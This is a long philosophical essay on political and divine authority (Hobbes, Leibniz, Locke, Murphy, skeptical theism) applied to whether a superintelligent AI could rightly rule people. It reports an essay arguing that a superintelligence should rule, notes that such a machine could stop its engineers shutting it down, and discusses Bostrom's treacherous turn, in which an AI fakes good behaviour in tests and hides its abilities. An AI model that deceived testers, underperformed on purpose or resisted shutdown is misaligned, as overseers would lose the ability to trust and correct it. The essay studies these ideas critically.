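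Hobbes set a very high standard, however, because the ruler's power must be irresistible. An AI that could beat every army in the world would still be resistible if it needed people to supply its electricity and replace its chips. If two companies each built a superintelligence and neither machine could defeat the other, neither would have the right to rule. People also could not easily tell when a machine had met the standard, because years of unbroken obedience might mean that resistance was impossible or only that nobody had organised any.

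If a machine did have irresistible power, Hobbes's argument would give it a freedom to rule, but would give people a duty to obey only if weakness can create one. If weakness cannot, people who tried to sabotage the machine might be reckless, but they would not be breaking any duty to it. Leibniz notes that Hobbes himself allowed a condemned criminal to do whatever he could to save his life.

Leibniz's example of the two judges applies easily to AI. Suppose two copies of the same model review a woman's claim for disability benefit and reject it for the same reasons. The first copy controls the payments, and the second is running on a test server. If power made decisions just, only the first rejection would be just. But an official checking whether the woman was treated fairly would look at her medical records and the rules, and knowing which copy controlled the payments would not help.

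The invincible being in Leibniz's essay is a fair description of a superintelligence that no longer needed people. His reply to Hobbes implies that such a machine could still act unjustly. Leibniz thought God acts justly because God takes pleasure in perfection. A trained system might take no such pleasure, as in Dung's example of an AI that cares only about revenue, so Leibniz's argument does not show that the machine would act justly.

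Leibniz also accused Hobbes of confusing a right with the ability to enjoy it. A man who builds a house still owns it after soldiers have driven him out, even if there is no judge to give it back. Likewise, people who could no longer enforce their rights against an AI would still have them, and would be correct to say it was wronging them.

Hobbes's own definition of reigning requires published laws, which excludes one kind of AI control. A system might control people as reliably as any king by quietly choosing what news they saw and which job offers reached them, but it would not reign over them, because it would have published no laws.

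### What the makers of an AI own

Since people make the AI, Locke's argument about makers could favour only its developers. Developers come closer than parents to meeting his conditions, because they intend to build a model and choose its design. But they produce its abilities by training it on data and cannot fully explain how it arrives at its answers, just as the father in Locke's argument does not know how his child's body works. Millions of other people wrote much of the training data, and they could dispute the company's claim to the whole product.

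These doubts matter little while the AI is a tool. A company can own a machine that it does not fully understand, as people owned yeast and cattle long before they understood the biology. The doubts would matter much more if the AI could understand moral rules and govern itself by them. Locke, as quoted by Jorati, held that a person's freedom is "grounded on his having Reason". An AI with reason in that sense would be in the same position as the woman made from chemicals. Its makers might still be justified in restraining it if it was dangerous, but having built it would not be enough to justify this.

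Whatever rights the company has over its AI, Locke's argument gives it none over the public, whom it did not make. The owner of a bridge may charge a toll but may not tell travellers how to vote, even if the bridge is the only route to the market, a situation Locke compared to a dagger at the throat. If a company's AI ran a country's hospitals and banks, the company could threaten to switch it off, and the government might have to give in. But the threat would not create a duty to obey the company or an AI acting on its behalf.

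The company might answer that people consented when they signed up. This answer has some force against Locke, who thought that merely travelling on a country's roads counted as tacit consent to its laws. David Hume later compared such consent to that of a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. People who cannot get medical care or a bank account without using a particular AI are in much the same position. In any case, a customer who accepts the terms of a service agrees only to rules for using it and does not thereby accept a ruler.

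Locke's argument from equality is less secure. It depends on people having the same faculties, and Locke thought that human beings may use the lower animals for their own purposes. A superintelligence might be as far above people in ability as people are above cattle. One reply is that Locke ties freedom to enough reason to understand and follow the moral law. Adults with that much reason keep their freedom when something cleverer comes along, just as they do when they meet a genius. Another reply is that only God may set one of his creatures over the others, though this will persuade only believers.

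### The case for an AI Leviathan

Some Christians have used Hobbes to argue for rule by AI. *The ASI Leviathan*, an essay from a Christian transhumanist newsletter, holds that an artificial superintelligence "must rule to shepherd human flourishing". (Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human limits.) The essay points to political polarisation and competition between states for military and economic dominance, and asks whether the world needs a single arbiter. It draws on Hobbes's account of human government, in which frightened people accept a sovereign for the sake of peace, not on his account of God.

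The superintelligence described in the essay would prevent wars and pandemics and punish aggression so quickly that nobody could gain by it. It would leave people free to worship, create and dissent, intervening only to prevent harm. It would allow inequalities only where they helped the worst off, and protect families and traditions. The essay cites Paul's statement in Romans 13 that governing authorities exist to restrain evil. It also calls the machine "a steward, not a savior" and warns against making it a false god.

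The argument from security is stronger now than it was in 1651. Hobbes thought sovereign states were always poised for war with one another, but he did not propose a world sovereign, because states could still protect their subjects' work and lives. Nuclear weapons have made that protection much less certain. A world government run by people would have to overcome each nation's suspicion that its rivals would control it. A machine that favoured no nation might be easier to accept, although some company or state would have to build it, and other countries would want to know what the builder had trained it to do.

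The need for a ruler does not give authority to whoever can do the job. For Hobbes, that authority came from an agreement among the subjects. The essay describes no such agreement, and it considers the possibility that a superintelligence will simply end up managing the planet. If that happened without anyone's consent, a defender who relied on Hobbes would have only the argument from irresistible power.

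The essay also calls for every part of the system to be open to criticism and correction. Hobbes would not have allowed this, because in his theory subjects make their agreement with one another and the sovereign promises them nothing. Locke thought this arrangement absurd, and wrote that people who accepted it would be taking care to avoid polecats and foxes while thinking it safe to be eaten by lions. Leibniz argued that the agreement must be provisional even on Hobbes's principles, because people still judge for themselves whether they are safe, and the transfer of power lasts only as long as they think they are.

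A provisional agreement suits the idea of a steward much better, but it requires that people can take the power back. The essay's machine is supposed to deter violence "with certainty", and a machine that could do this to every government on earth could probably also stop its engineers from shutting it down. Its designers would have to choose between a weaker machine that people could remove and a stronger one that people could correct only if it was willing.

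## Whether a perfect God must be obeyed

Leibniz thought that God's right to rule came from his perfect goodness. In *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002), the philosopher Mark Murphy argues that perfect goodness is not enough to give God this right, even when combined with unlimited knowledge and power. Murphy, a Catholic, believes that such a God exists. He thinks people are very unreasonable if they do not submit to God's authority, but that God has no authority over them until they submit.

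### Murphy's two theses

Murphy distinguishes two easily confused claims. The compliance thesis is that people have decisive reason to do whatever God tells them to do, meaning that not doing it would be unreasonable, all things considered. The authority thesis is that God's commands themselves create duties for everyone. Murphy accepts the compliance thesis and rejects the authority thesis.

One argument for the compliance thesis is that sincerely commanding someone to do something implies that the person has decisive reason to do it. God cannot be insincere or mistaken, so anyone God commands to do something has decisive reason to do it, as the thesis claims.

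A person can have decisive reason to do what God commands without the command being a source of that reason. Suppose God tells a woman to stop drinking because drink is killing her. She already had decisive reason to stop before God spoke. For God to have authority over her, his command would have to be part of what gives her that reason. *Understanding Divine Authority* (Dodsworth, 2011) reports Murphy's example of a small community whose members have all agreed to obey a representative body on public matters. The body decrees that everyone should drive on the right. Its decree is then part of each driver's reason for keeping right. The rest of the reason is that she agreed to obey, that people ought to keep such agreements, and that traffic is a public matter.

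### Why perfection, ownership and gratitude fall short

Murphy describes human beings as "in large measure self-directing", because they can understand reasons for action, weigh them and decide what to do. Murphy therefore presumes that nobody has authority over them unless there is a good argument for it.

God's perfections do not give people a duty to obey him. His knowledge makes him an expert whom people should believe, and his goodness guarantees that his advice is never malicious, but being an expert does not give him authority. His power to punish gives people a motive to comply, as a robber's gun does, but not a duty. Hadsell (2024), in *Divine authority as divine parenthood*, agrees with Murphy on these points.

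Murphy also rejects the reply, which a believer might give, that authority is itself a perfection and so a perfect being must have it. One difficulty is that a ruler's authority depends on what other people have a duty to do, and an account of God's excellence does not by itself settle that.

Even if God owns people because he made them, his ownership does not explain why they should obey him either. That requires a further principle, because an owner's rights mainly concern what other people may do with his property. They may not take it or stop him using it. If a farmer shuts his horse in a stable, a neighbour who lets it out wrongs him, but the horse has no duty to stay.

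Murphy gives the example of a man whose friend saves his life. Gratitude might require him to give her his baseball-card collection, and he is an ingrate if he keeps it, but the cards are still his until he hands them over. Similarly, people may owe God their submission in return for their existence, but God would not have authority over them until they submitted.

Pruss (2007) explains the logical mistake that Murphy found in many arguments of this kind. Their premises are that everyone ought to love or thank God and that everyone who does so must obey him. Their conclusion, that everyone must obey him, does not follow. Suppose a surgeon ought to remove a tumour, and ought to stitch the wound if she removes it. If she never operates, she is at fault for not removing the tumour, but she is not also at fault for leaving the patient without stitches.

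Murphy also considers whether divine command theory could establish God's authority. He argues that God's authority does not follow from the causal and supervenience versions of the theory. It does follow from Adams's reductive version, but Murphy thinks that version is false. So a reader who accepts Adams's theory can resist Murphy's conclusion, but she has to defend the whole theory to do so.

### Authority by submission

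Murphy himself holds that God gains authority over people when they let his decisions take the place of their own. Dodsworth compares this to joining the army, where a sergeant's orders bind a person only once she enlists. Unlike a recruit, a person who submits to God does so in every part of her life.

Murphy thinks that submitting to God is a decision to let God settle how to act on principles that are too vague to follow as they stand. For example, a man who knows that he should not drink to excess might let his wife decide how much is too much. Murphy argues that a properly considered decision stands until the person has an adequate reason to reopen it. Until then, if the wife sets the limit at two glasses, her verdict is part of the man's reason for stopping there. Murphy does not think that submission is a kind of promise. On one influential theory, breaking a promise is wrong because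 it lets down someone who was relying on it, and nobody can let down a God who knows in advance what everyone will do.

Murphy gives three reasons for submitting to God: God weighs reasons perfectly, people owe him gratitude, and a common ruler helps them coordinate. Murphy considers these reasons decisive, and writes that people can stay outside God's authority only through "the deepest unreasonableness". On this account, someone who has not submitted and works on a holy day is at fault for not submitting, but she has not disobeyed anyone with authority over her.

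Dodsworth doubts that a private decision can create authority. He imagines deciding to dress however a television meteorologist recommends. If he then puts on something else, he is inconsistent, but the meteorologist has no more right to complain than anyone else. If she recommends a parka on a hot day, he can simply stop following her. Dodsworth argues that real authority includes the standing to hold people to account, as a sergeant can have a soldier disciplined.

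He also finds Murphy's reasons for submitting too weak. People can benefit from a mechanic's advice without submitting to the mechanic, and someone who helps a friend move house usually wants the friend to be grateful, not indebted. The mechanic example is a little unfair to Murphy, because a driver may sensibly overrule a mechanic who does not know what she can afford, whereas overruling a God who never makes mistakes would always be a mistake. Even so, a person could follow God's advice every time without giving him authority over her.

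### God as a parent

Hadsell wants to show that God has authority whether or not people accept it. He argues as follows:

1. Anyone who causes a child to exist has a duty to care for it, much as a driver who injures someone has a duty to help her.
2. God caused every human being to exist, and people have a deep need that only a relationship with God can satisfy. Abandoning them would be disrespectful, as when a father walks out on his family without good reason.
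3. God is holy and people are not, so he must make them holy before they can have this relationship.
4. He cannot do this by simply rewriting their characters, because that would violate their dignity. He has to train them, and for that he needs to be able to give them binding commands.
5. God therefore has the authority to give such commands, since he could not otherwise do his duty.

On Hadsell's account, God's authority exists only to make people holy, so a command to do something vile would not bind anyone. He argues that God also has authority over a rebel who wants no relationship with him. He thinks the rebel still longs for God deep down, and that a parent does not lose authority just because a child is especially disobedient.

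Swan replied that August in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?* (2026). He argues that parents have authority over small children because the children cannot yet direct their own lives. A mother whose grown-up son is about to ruin himself financially may warn him and plead with him, but she can no longer order him to be home by nine. Hadsell had pointed out that parents' duties may last for a child's whole life. Swan accepts this but denies that their authority lasts as long.

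Hadsell's comparison with the driver seems to support Swan. The driver has a duty to help the woman he has injured, but if she is an adult and fully conscious, he may not choose her surgeon or order her to have an operation. If he needs her cooperation to do his duty, he has to ask for it. Hadsell might answer that in matters of holiness all adults are like small children. But an adult beginner on the violin may be as unskilled as any child, and she still chooses her own teacher.

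Swan proposes covenant, a public agreement that creates obligations, in place of parenthood. In Exodus, Moses presents God's terms to the Israelites at Mount Sinai and they accept. Later generations renew the agreement several times, and the whole people hears it read aloud every seventh year. Its dietary laws bind the Israelites but not their neighbours. Swan also likes that a covenant works through general rules that people have had a chance to consider. A parent, by contrast, may make one daughter finish her homework at the kitchen table and let her more reliable sister decide for herself.

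Hadsell thinks it would be strange if God had no authority over a large part of humanity. Swan reads the Bible as depicting just that. Genesis 9 is awkward for Swan's reading, because God tells Noah and his sons that he will demand an accounting for every human life taken, without asking them to agree. Swan replies that everyone already has reason not to kill. This reply explains why killing is wrong, but not what entitles God to call the killer to account.

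### Accountability without acknowledgement

The philosopher John Hare thinks Murphy's theory fails on this point, according to the Moral Apologetics summary *John Hare's God's Command, Chapter 2*. Hare distinguishes subjective authority, which a ruler has only over people who acknowledge it, from objective authority, which does not depend on acknowledgement. Similarly, he says, a medical treatment can be good for a patient who does not believe in it. Judaism, Christianity and Islam traditionally teach that God rightly judges believers and unbelievers alike. Murphy can say that an unbeliever is unreasonable, but being unreasonable does not make her answerable to God.

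Hare's medical comparison does little to undermine Murphy's view. Murphy agrees that people have reasons they fail to recognise, and a doctor is not entitled to impose a treatment just because it would be good for the patient. Hare's point about judgment is a stronger objection. A thief cannot escape conviction by saying that she never accepted the criminal law, and most believers think of God's judgment in the same way. They would have to give up part of their tradition to accept Murphy's view, but this does not explain where God's jurisdiction comes from.

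Hare traces the duty to obey God to the principle that God is to be loved and therefore obeyed, which he thinks people can know just by understanding its terms. Hadsell reports the complaint that Hare never explains why people have a duty to love what is good. Hare's principle also needs a link between loving God and obeying him.

### Obedience as part of love

Pruss tries to supply that link without repeating the surgeon's fallacy. He distinguishes an act that follows another, as stitching a wound follows removing a tumour, from an act that is part of another, as handing over money is part of paying a debt. Anyone who has a duty to pay a debt therefore has a duty to hand over the money. Likewise, if obeying God is part of loving him, then a duty to love God includes a duty to obey him, and people have that duty even if they do not love him.

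For Pruss, loving someone partly means treating that person's reasons as one's own. If a man commits himself to vegetarianism, his choice gives a friend who invites him to dinner a reason to cook without meat, even if neither thinks eating meat is wrong. God's choices should count for more, because God has greater dignity and has already weighed everyone's desires and plans correctly. Pruss concludes that even a person who loved God only as much as herself would have to give way when God's will conflicted with her aims.

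The dinner example supports less than this, because the host should serve her friend a vegetarian meal, but he cannot oblige her to become a vegetarian. In Pruss's argument, God is different largely because he has weighed everything correctly, and Murphy would say that this makes him a perfect adviser. Pruss also concedes that God's commands are only evidence of his will, and that people must obey the will itself. If so, the commands do not themselves create the duty, although the authority thesis requires them to.

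Not everyone accepts that there is a duty to love God. Hadsell discusses an argument by William Bell and Graham Renz that nobody should impose intimate relationships on independent people as a duty. Dodsworth also bases obedience on love, but argues only that Christians who already love God would violate that relationship by refusing to submit to him.

### The mountain over Sinai

If God's authority depends on people's agreement, it matters how he obtained that agreement. Sefaria's *'At the Foot of the Mountain'* includes a story about this from the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate (Shabbat 88a). Exodus says that the Israelites stood at the foot of Mount Sinai, which Rabbi Avdimi takes to mean that they stood underneath it. In his reading, God turned the mountain over above them like a tub and told them that if they accepted the Torah, his law, all would be well,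 and that if they did not, they would be buried there.

Rav Aha called the story a great protest against the Torah. Novick (2015), in *Standing Under Sinai*, explains that the word for protest, *moda'a*, refers to a document in which witnesses testify that someone entered into a transaction against his will. Such a document could release Israel from the agreement. Rava answered that the Jews accepted the Torah again, this time willingly, in the days of Ahasuerus, the Persian king in the Book of Esther. Blidstein (1992), in *In the Shadow of the Mountain*, points out that both rabbis assume a coerced acceptance is not enough.

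Blidstein argues that Rabbi Avdimi's story is unusual. In an older version the Israelites shelter under the mountain from the thunder and lightning. In another early text they bargain with God, refusing to be collectively responsible for sins that individuals commit in secret, and God gives way. A third text compares God to a king who arrives in a province and asks, "May I be your king?" The people ask what he has ever done for them. He builds them a wall, brings in water and fights their battles, and when he asks again they say yes. This king is in much the same position as God in Murphy's theory, because his good works give the people a reason to accept him, but he does not become their king until they accept.

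Some interpreters think God was not threatening the Israelites but simply telling them that the world would return to chaos without the Torah. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Freedom, Coercion, and the Nature of the Covenant*, Rabbi Meir Simcha of Dvinsk thought the mountain may have been figurative but the coercion was real, since the experience of God's presence made it practically impossible to refuse. Murphy could easily accept the chaos reading, because having an overwhelming reason to agree does not make an agreement unfree. Meir Simcha's reading is harder for him, because Murphy's argument that a decision stands applies to decisions people have properly considered, and people too overawed to consider refusing have not really weighed the reasons for submitting.

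Rava's answer has the advantage that by the end of Esther nobody was threatening the Jews, who had just survived a plot to exterminate them. In the verse he cites, they undertake to celebrate Purim, the festival that marks their escape, and he takes this to confirm what their ancestors had accepted at Sinai. But if the Torah became binding only in Esther's time, it is hard to see why God was entitled to punish Israel for breaking it in earlier centuries, a difficulty Yeshivat Har Etzion also raises. In the verse, the Jews also accept on behalf of their descendants, who had no say. The repeated renewals Swan describes would help with this if each generation could have refused.

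### An AI, a city and a bridge

These writers discuss God, not machines, so applying their distinctions to AI is an inference. Suppose an AI monitors a city's bridges, and 19 of its last 20 warnings have been correct. It now tells the city to close a bridge at six o'clock because a cable is failing.

The city's transport director has an excellent reason to comply. Closing the bridge would delay drivers by an hour, and a collapse could kill dozens of people, so she should close it even if such warnings were right only one time in ten. But closing the bridge is right because of the danger, and the warning is her evidence of that danger. She would have the same reason if an inspector had found the damage, and she would lose it if technicians discovered that the AI had misread a broken sensor. She also has a duty to close the bridge because her job is to keep the public safe. If she leaves it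 open, she wrongs the people who drive across it, but she does not disobey the AI.

Suppose the cable will certainly hold until midnight, and closing at seven would let the rush-hour traffic clear. She may choose seven if the AI is only an expert, but if it has authority, she has a duty to obey it and close at six. On Raz's theory, a good enough record might give the AI that authority. Murphy's arguments about God imply that even a perfect record would make the AI a perfect adviser but give it no authority.

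Suppose the city council has voted that the AI's closure orders bind the transport department until the council cancels them. The director must close the bridge at six, even though seven would be just as safe. This duty exists only because the city agreed to it, so a neighbouring town that received the same message but had held no vote would have no such duty. The vote also meets Dodsworth's objection about the meteorologist. If the director had only resolved privately to follow the AI, she could have dropped the resolution at any time. After the vote she is accountable to the council, which can discipline her, although the AI may have no standing to complain.

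Whether the council's agreement is binding depends partly on why refusing would have been ruinous. If the bridges were decaying too fast for human inspectors to keep up, the council may have felt it had no choice, but nobody had threatened it. A patient who agrees to an operation because she will otherwise die has still given valid consent. But if the company that runs the AI had threatened to switch off the city's traffic lights unless the council voted yes, the council could make Rav Aha's protest, and the agreement would not bind it.

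The hardest case is one in which nobody makes a threat but the city has come to depend on the AI. Perhaps the city dismissed its inspectors years ago to save money, and now only the AI can tell which bridges are safe. An agreement to obey it might reasonably cover closing bridges, since the emergency requires that, but it should not cover more. A patient who needs her appendix out does not agree to let the surgeon manage her finances. The complete submission Murphy describes makes sense only if the ruler is never wrong, and this AI is wrong about one time in twenty.

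Rava's answer suggests that the city should vote again once the danger has passed. The council could make the AI's powers expire after a year and use that year to hire and train new inspectors. A second vote in favor would then be good evidence that the city accepted the arrangement freely. If the council hired nobody, the second vote would take place under the same pressure as the first.

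## The problem of evil and rulers with hidden reasons

Murphy and his critics take God's goodness as given and ask what follows from it. But people usually have to judge a ruler by what it does and allows, and the amount of suffering in the world is an obvious reason to doubt that a good God rules it. Many believers reply that God has reasons people cannot see. Any ruler much wiser than its subjects, good or bad, could say the same.

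### Rowe's fawn

In 1979 the philosopher William Rowe described a forest fire that traps a fawn. The fawn is horribly burned and takes several days to die. Nobody sees it, so nobody can help it or learn anything from its death. *Experimental philosophy and the problem of evil* sets out the argument that Rowe built on cases like this:

1. Some intense suffering is pointless. An all-powerful, all-knowing being could have prevented it without losing a greater good or allowing something equally bad or worse.
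2. An all-knowing and wholly good being would prevent any suffering of that kind if it could.
3. Therefore no being is all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good.

Many of Rowe's opponents accept the second premise, so the dispute is mainly about the first. Rowe could not prove it, since the fawn's agony might have been necessary for something. But he thought it reasonable to believe, because the usual theodicies (explanations of why a good and all-powerful God permits evil) do not fit the case. Nobody's misuse of free will caused the fawn's suffering, and the suffering did not improve anyone's character. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* reconstructs the reasoning, people think hard about the case, find no good that would justify the suffering, and conclude that there probably is none. Rowe added that even if the fawn's death had a hidden purpose, it is hard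 to believe that every such death has one.

### The skeptical theist's reply

Skeptical theists hold that our failure to see a reason for an evil is no evidence that God lacks one. Stephen Wykstra introduced the modern version in 1984. He later called Rowe's step a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect that is too small to see. He argued that looking for something and not finding it is evidence of its absence only if you would probably have seen it if it were there. A doctor who drops a needle on the floor cannot conclude that it is free of bacteria just by looking at it. Wykstra thought God's reasons were similarly hard to see, and suggested that people understand God's purposes about as well as a one-month-old baby understands its parents'.

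Michael Bergmann argues that people have no good reason to think that the goods they know about are a fair sample of all the goods there are. In the same way, a gardener who has only grown habaneros should not draw conclusions about when all hot peppers flower. Bergmann claims only that people cannot tell whether the sample is fair, not that it is unfair.

Rowe turned the comparison with parents against Wykstra. Parents may put a child through painful surgery that she cannot understand, but loving parents do not leave her alone in the hospital. A God who could not explain his reasons could at least comfort people who suffer. Skeptical theists answer that God's silence may also serve a purpose nobody can see. This answer is consistent, but if hidden purposes can excuse both the suffering and the silence, it is hard to think of anything they could not excuse.

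Skeptical theists also compare God to a chess grandmaster. A novice may not see why the grandmaster has given up a bishop, but she would be foolish to call it a blunder. She trusts the move because she knows he is trying to win and usually does. The comparison helps a ruler only if people already have similar grounds for trusting that ruler, and Rowe and his opponents disagree about whether people have such grounds in God's case.

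### What hidden reasons do to the evidence

Suppose that the citizens of a country think there is a 50% chance that their ruler is good. The ruler then closes a region's only hospital and gives no explanation. A good ruler would have a 10% chance of making a decision that looked this harmful, and a bad ruler a 40% chance. Out of 1,000 such rulers, half of them good, 50 good ones and 200 bad ones would close the hospital. The chance that this ruler is good has therefore fallen to 50 in 250, or 20%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

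(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2

A defender of the ruler might object that it is far too wise for anyone to say how often a good ruler would close a hospital. The 0.1 then becomes an unknown, *x*, between 0 and 1, and the chance that the ruler is good becomes *x* / (*x* + 0.4). This could be anything from 0, if a good ruler would never close the hospital, to 71%, if a good ruler certainly would. The closure is evidence against the ruler if *x* is below 0.4 and evidence in its favour if *x* is above 0.4, and the citizens cannot tell which. They also don't know how likely a good ruler would be to open a hospital, so they would have the same problem if the ruler opened one. If they know nothing about how a good ruler would behave, no decision can be evidence for or against the ruler.

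Climenhaga makes this argument about God in *If We Can't Tell What Theism Predicts*. Bergmann and Peter van Inwagen say that nobody can tell how likely the world's evils would be if God existed. Climenhaga shows that, if they are right, we can tell only that the probability that God exists, given those evils, lies between zero and some upper limit. Further evidence can move only the upper limit. If the citizens learn that their ruler has done something they know to be three times as likely from a good ruler as from a bad one, the upper limit on the probability that the ruler is good rises from 71% to 88%, but the lower limit stays at zero because three times zero is zero. Climenhaga concludes that anyone who accepts Bergmann and van Inwagen's claim about evil should be an agnostic.

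One possible response is that single evils, such as the fawn's death, are unfathomable, but people can still estimate how likely the total amount of evil would be if God existed. *The Limits of Skeptical Theism* (Simek, 2025) argues that this fails because the total is made up of the single cases. Similarly, citizens who excuse each closed hospital as beyond their understanding cannot then claim to judge the ruler's record as a whole.

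The citizens do not need exact figures, though. Climenhaga points out that someone can see that one tree is twice as tall as another without knowing either tree's height. Similarly, the citizens may have no idea how often good rulers close hospitals and still be confident that bad rulers do it more often. To block the argument from evil in this way, a skeptical theist has to deny that people can make even that rough comparison about God.

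Wykstra and Timothy Perrine defend a more modest position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. They argue that the same kind of evidence can rule out some versions of a theory and then stop counting against the rest. For example, sunrises and sunsets rule out the theory that the earth circles the sun with one side always facing it. But once people accept that the earth spins, further sunrises are not evidence against the theory that it circles the sun.

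The same can happen with the ruler. Suppose that three-quarters of good rulers would never close a hospital without explaining why, and that the other quarter have a 40% chance of doing so, the same as bad rulers. The average for good rulers is still 10%, so the first unexplained closure still lowers the chance that this ruler is good to 20%. Further unexplained closures then have no effect, however many there are, because any good ruler who made the first is as likely as a bad one to make another.

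On this view, a believer can admit that evil is some evidence against God without having to count every new case as further evidence. But it offers little comfort to the citizens, who can no longer use decisions of this kind to tell a good ruler that does not explain itself from a bad one. They will have to look for other evidence.

### Whether to prevent an evil that may have a purpose

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), Danaher imagines a walker in the woods who finds a small child tied to a tree, bleeding and close to death. Obviously she should free the child and call an ambulance. But if she is a skeptical theist, she believes that God would have a good reason for letting the child die and that she should not expect to see it. For all she knows, a rescue would prevent some greater good. Scott Sehon concludes that she should have no confidence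 in any of her moral judgments. Critics like Sehon think a view that makes the rescue doubtful must be wrong, though they do not expect believers to leave the child there.

Some skeptical theists reply that the walker can follow God's command to help people in need. Stephen Maitzen objects that scriptures contain many supposed commands that believers ignore. Believers often decide which ones are genuine by asking what God would have reason to command, which is the kind of reasoning skeptical theists reject in Rowe. *Sceptical theism, divine commands, and love* (2024) also objects that relying on commands in this way makes love impossible. It argues that loving relationships and people's well-being have to play a part in how a person decides what to do. A walker who freed the child only to obey a command would do the right thing without caring about the child.

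A better reply distinguishes a reason for an evil from a reason for leaving other people to prevent it. A mother may let her daughter get a bad mark instead of forcing her to do her homework. The bad mark does no good in itself, but the girl gets a chance to become responsible. Likewise, God may have no use for the child's death but a good reason to leave the rescue to the walker, in which case she does not frustrate God's purpose by saving the child. This explains why she should act, but it is a hard thing to say about a child whom nobody finds, and it does not explain the fawn's suffering, because nobody was there to save it.

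Daniel Howard-Snyder adds that skeptical theists are no worse off than other people at judging right and wrong. Nobody knows all the distant effects of an action. If right and wrong depend on those effects, atheists can't judge them either, and if they depend on facts that people can know, skeptical theists can know those facts too.

A nurse who lives near the closed hospital is in a similar position to the walker. Even if she trusts that the ruler had a good reason for closing it, she has no reason to stop treating her neighbours.

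### Whether to believe a ruler's promises

A ruler might try to reassure people by telling them that everything will turn out well. Wielenberg (2025), in *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, argues that people could not know this from God's word. In earlier work he blamed skeptical theism for this problem, but he now accepts that the modest claims of writers like Bergmann do not cause it. He instead blames the amount of unexplained evil together with what he considers God's record of deception.

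Wielenberg first argues that, if God exists, the best explanation for so much unexplained evil is "opaque theism", the view that people generally have little understanding of why God acts as he does. He then turns to Matthew's gospel, where Jesus describes the end of the age and tells his disciples that "this generation will not pass away" before it comes. Early Christians expected to see the end, but they did not. Christians have usually said either that the events did happen, despite appearances, or that Jesus was not talking about his listeners' lifetimes. Wielenberg finds both readings strained and thinks it more natural for a Christian to say that Jesus deceived the disciples, perhaps so that they would live as if the end could come at any moment.

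Wielenberg compares God to a waiter. A customer can normally assume that the waiter has not poisoned her coffee. If she finds out that he has poisoned and deceived other customers for reasons she cannot understand, she loses her grounds for thinking her coffee is safe, even though she has not learned that it is poisoned. Wielenberg says that Christians are in the same position with the promise of eternal life.

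He thinks the opacity and the deception do the most damage together. If God had deceived people for clear reasons, they could work out when he was likely to do it again. If his reasons were obscure but he had never deceived anyone, they could perhaps rely on his record.

A Christian can answer by denying that God has a record of deception. The traditional readings of Matthew may be strained, but she may find it harder to accept that God deceives people than to accept those readings. A non-Christian can say that Jesus was mistaken. Wielenberg also counts the Incarnation as a deception, because God appeared to be an ordinary man. This example is less convincing. A restaurant critic who dines anonymously may mislead the staff, but she tells them nothing false, and they have no reason to doubt her review.

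Some skeptical theists say that people can know things without ruling out every possible deception, as when they trust their eyes. This argument works better for beliefs about ordinary objects than for beliefs about life after death, where God's word may be the only evidence.

### Danaher's comparison with AI

Danaher uses the debate about evil to examine a warning in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Developers worried that an AI might be dangerous could test it in a closed environment and release it only if it behaved well. Bostrom warned that a sufficiently intelligent AI with bad aims would behave well during the tests and turn on people once it was too strong for them to stop. He called this the treacherous turn. Such an AI might also fail difficult tests on purpose to hide its abilities.

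Danaher thinks that Bostrom and the skeptical theists argue in the same way. Both respond to critics who reason from how something seems to how it is, and both reply that a far superior mind may have plans that people cannot follow. But skeptical theists use this reply to argue that what looks evil may serve a good purpose, while Bostrom uses it to argue that what looks good may serve a bad one. Danaher notes two other differences. God is supposed to be as intelligent and powerful as anything could be, which a superintelligence need not be. And if God made the universe, everything in it is some evidence of what he is like, whereas tests give us only a little evidence about an AI.

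Danaher draws two conflicting conclusions from the comparison and does not choose between them. The first is that the treacherous turn is an absurd idea. If good behaviour is never evidence of good aims, then any machine might be biding its time, even the self-driving cars and quiz-playing computers of 2015. Worrying about this would be like worrying that the sun may not rise tomorrow. The second is that Bostrom is right and should be more alarmed than he is. In that case, people should stop all AI research, because even its apparent benefits could be part of a long deception.

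Both conclusions seem too strong. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be good or bad, and a good one has a 99% chance of passing a safety test. If a bad one has a 30% chance, passing raises the probability that the AI is good from 50% to 77%. If a bad one also has a 99% chance, because it recognises the test and knows what the testers want, the probability stays at 50%. So people learn nothing from testing an AI that can fake good behaviour this well, but they may learn a good deal from testing one that can't, such as a self-driving car from 2015. Developers can also estimate how often a bad AI would pass. For example, they could deliberately train a model to have a bad aim and see whether their tests detect it. They would still have good reason not to release a highly capable AI if good behaviour in tests were the only evidence in its favour.

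The comparison also shows that if nobody can follow an AI's reasoning, its helpful decisions don't prove that it is good. Its admirers could easily make the mistake of treating those decisions as proof while excusing its harmful ones on the grounds that nobody can follow its reasoning.

### Whether an AI could explain evil

Skeptical theists rely on the limits of human understanding, and an AI might not share those limits. It might one day trace the consequences of the forest fire and report that the fawn's death had been necessary for some greater good. *Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God* (2025), published in *Religious Studies*, argues that this would not help, because an AI powerful enough to settle the problem of evil would probably be as opaque to people as the causal structure of the world. They would be relying on one alien intelligence to explain another. The paper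 also argues that the evils would not be defeated unless people had a "relational understanding" of why God permitted them, and that this understanding may be out of reach even for our post-human descendants.

An opaque AI can still give answers that people can check. Mathematicians, for example, can check a proof line by line without knowing how the AI found it. But a verdict on whether the fawn's suffering was justified would come with no such proof. It would depend on comparing everything that followed the fire with everything that would have happened otherwise, and people could not check that comparison without repeating it.

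Political decisions fall between these extremes. If an AI closed a hospital because the building was about to collapse, engineers could inspect the building. If it said the closure would prevent an epidemic thirty years later, people would have little to inspect, and the absence of an epidemic would not confirm the claim.

### Barta on power, knowledge and goodness

Believers look for hidden reasons for God allowing evil because an all-knowing and all-powerful God cannot be excused by ignorance or an inability to help. Barta (2023) argues in *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence* that a superintelligence may be unable to combine the best possible power and knowledge with the best possible goodness.

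Barta starts from the old argument that the existence of evil is incompatible with a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good. He grants that theologians can find ways round it, because physical laws do not limit God. But an AI is a physical system, and engineers who try to maximise several features of a physical system usually reach a point where improving one makes another worse. A car designer, for instance, may have to give up some fuel economy to get more speed. Engineers call the set of designs where such trade-offs are unavoidable the Pareto frontier.

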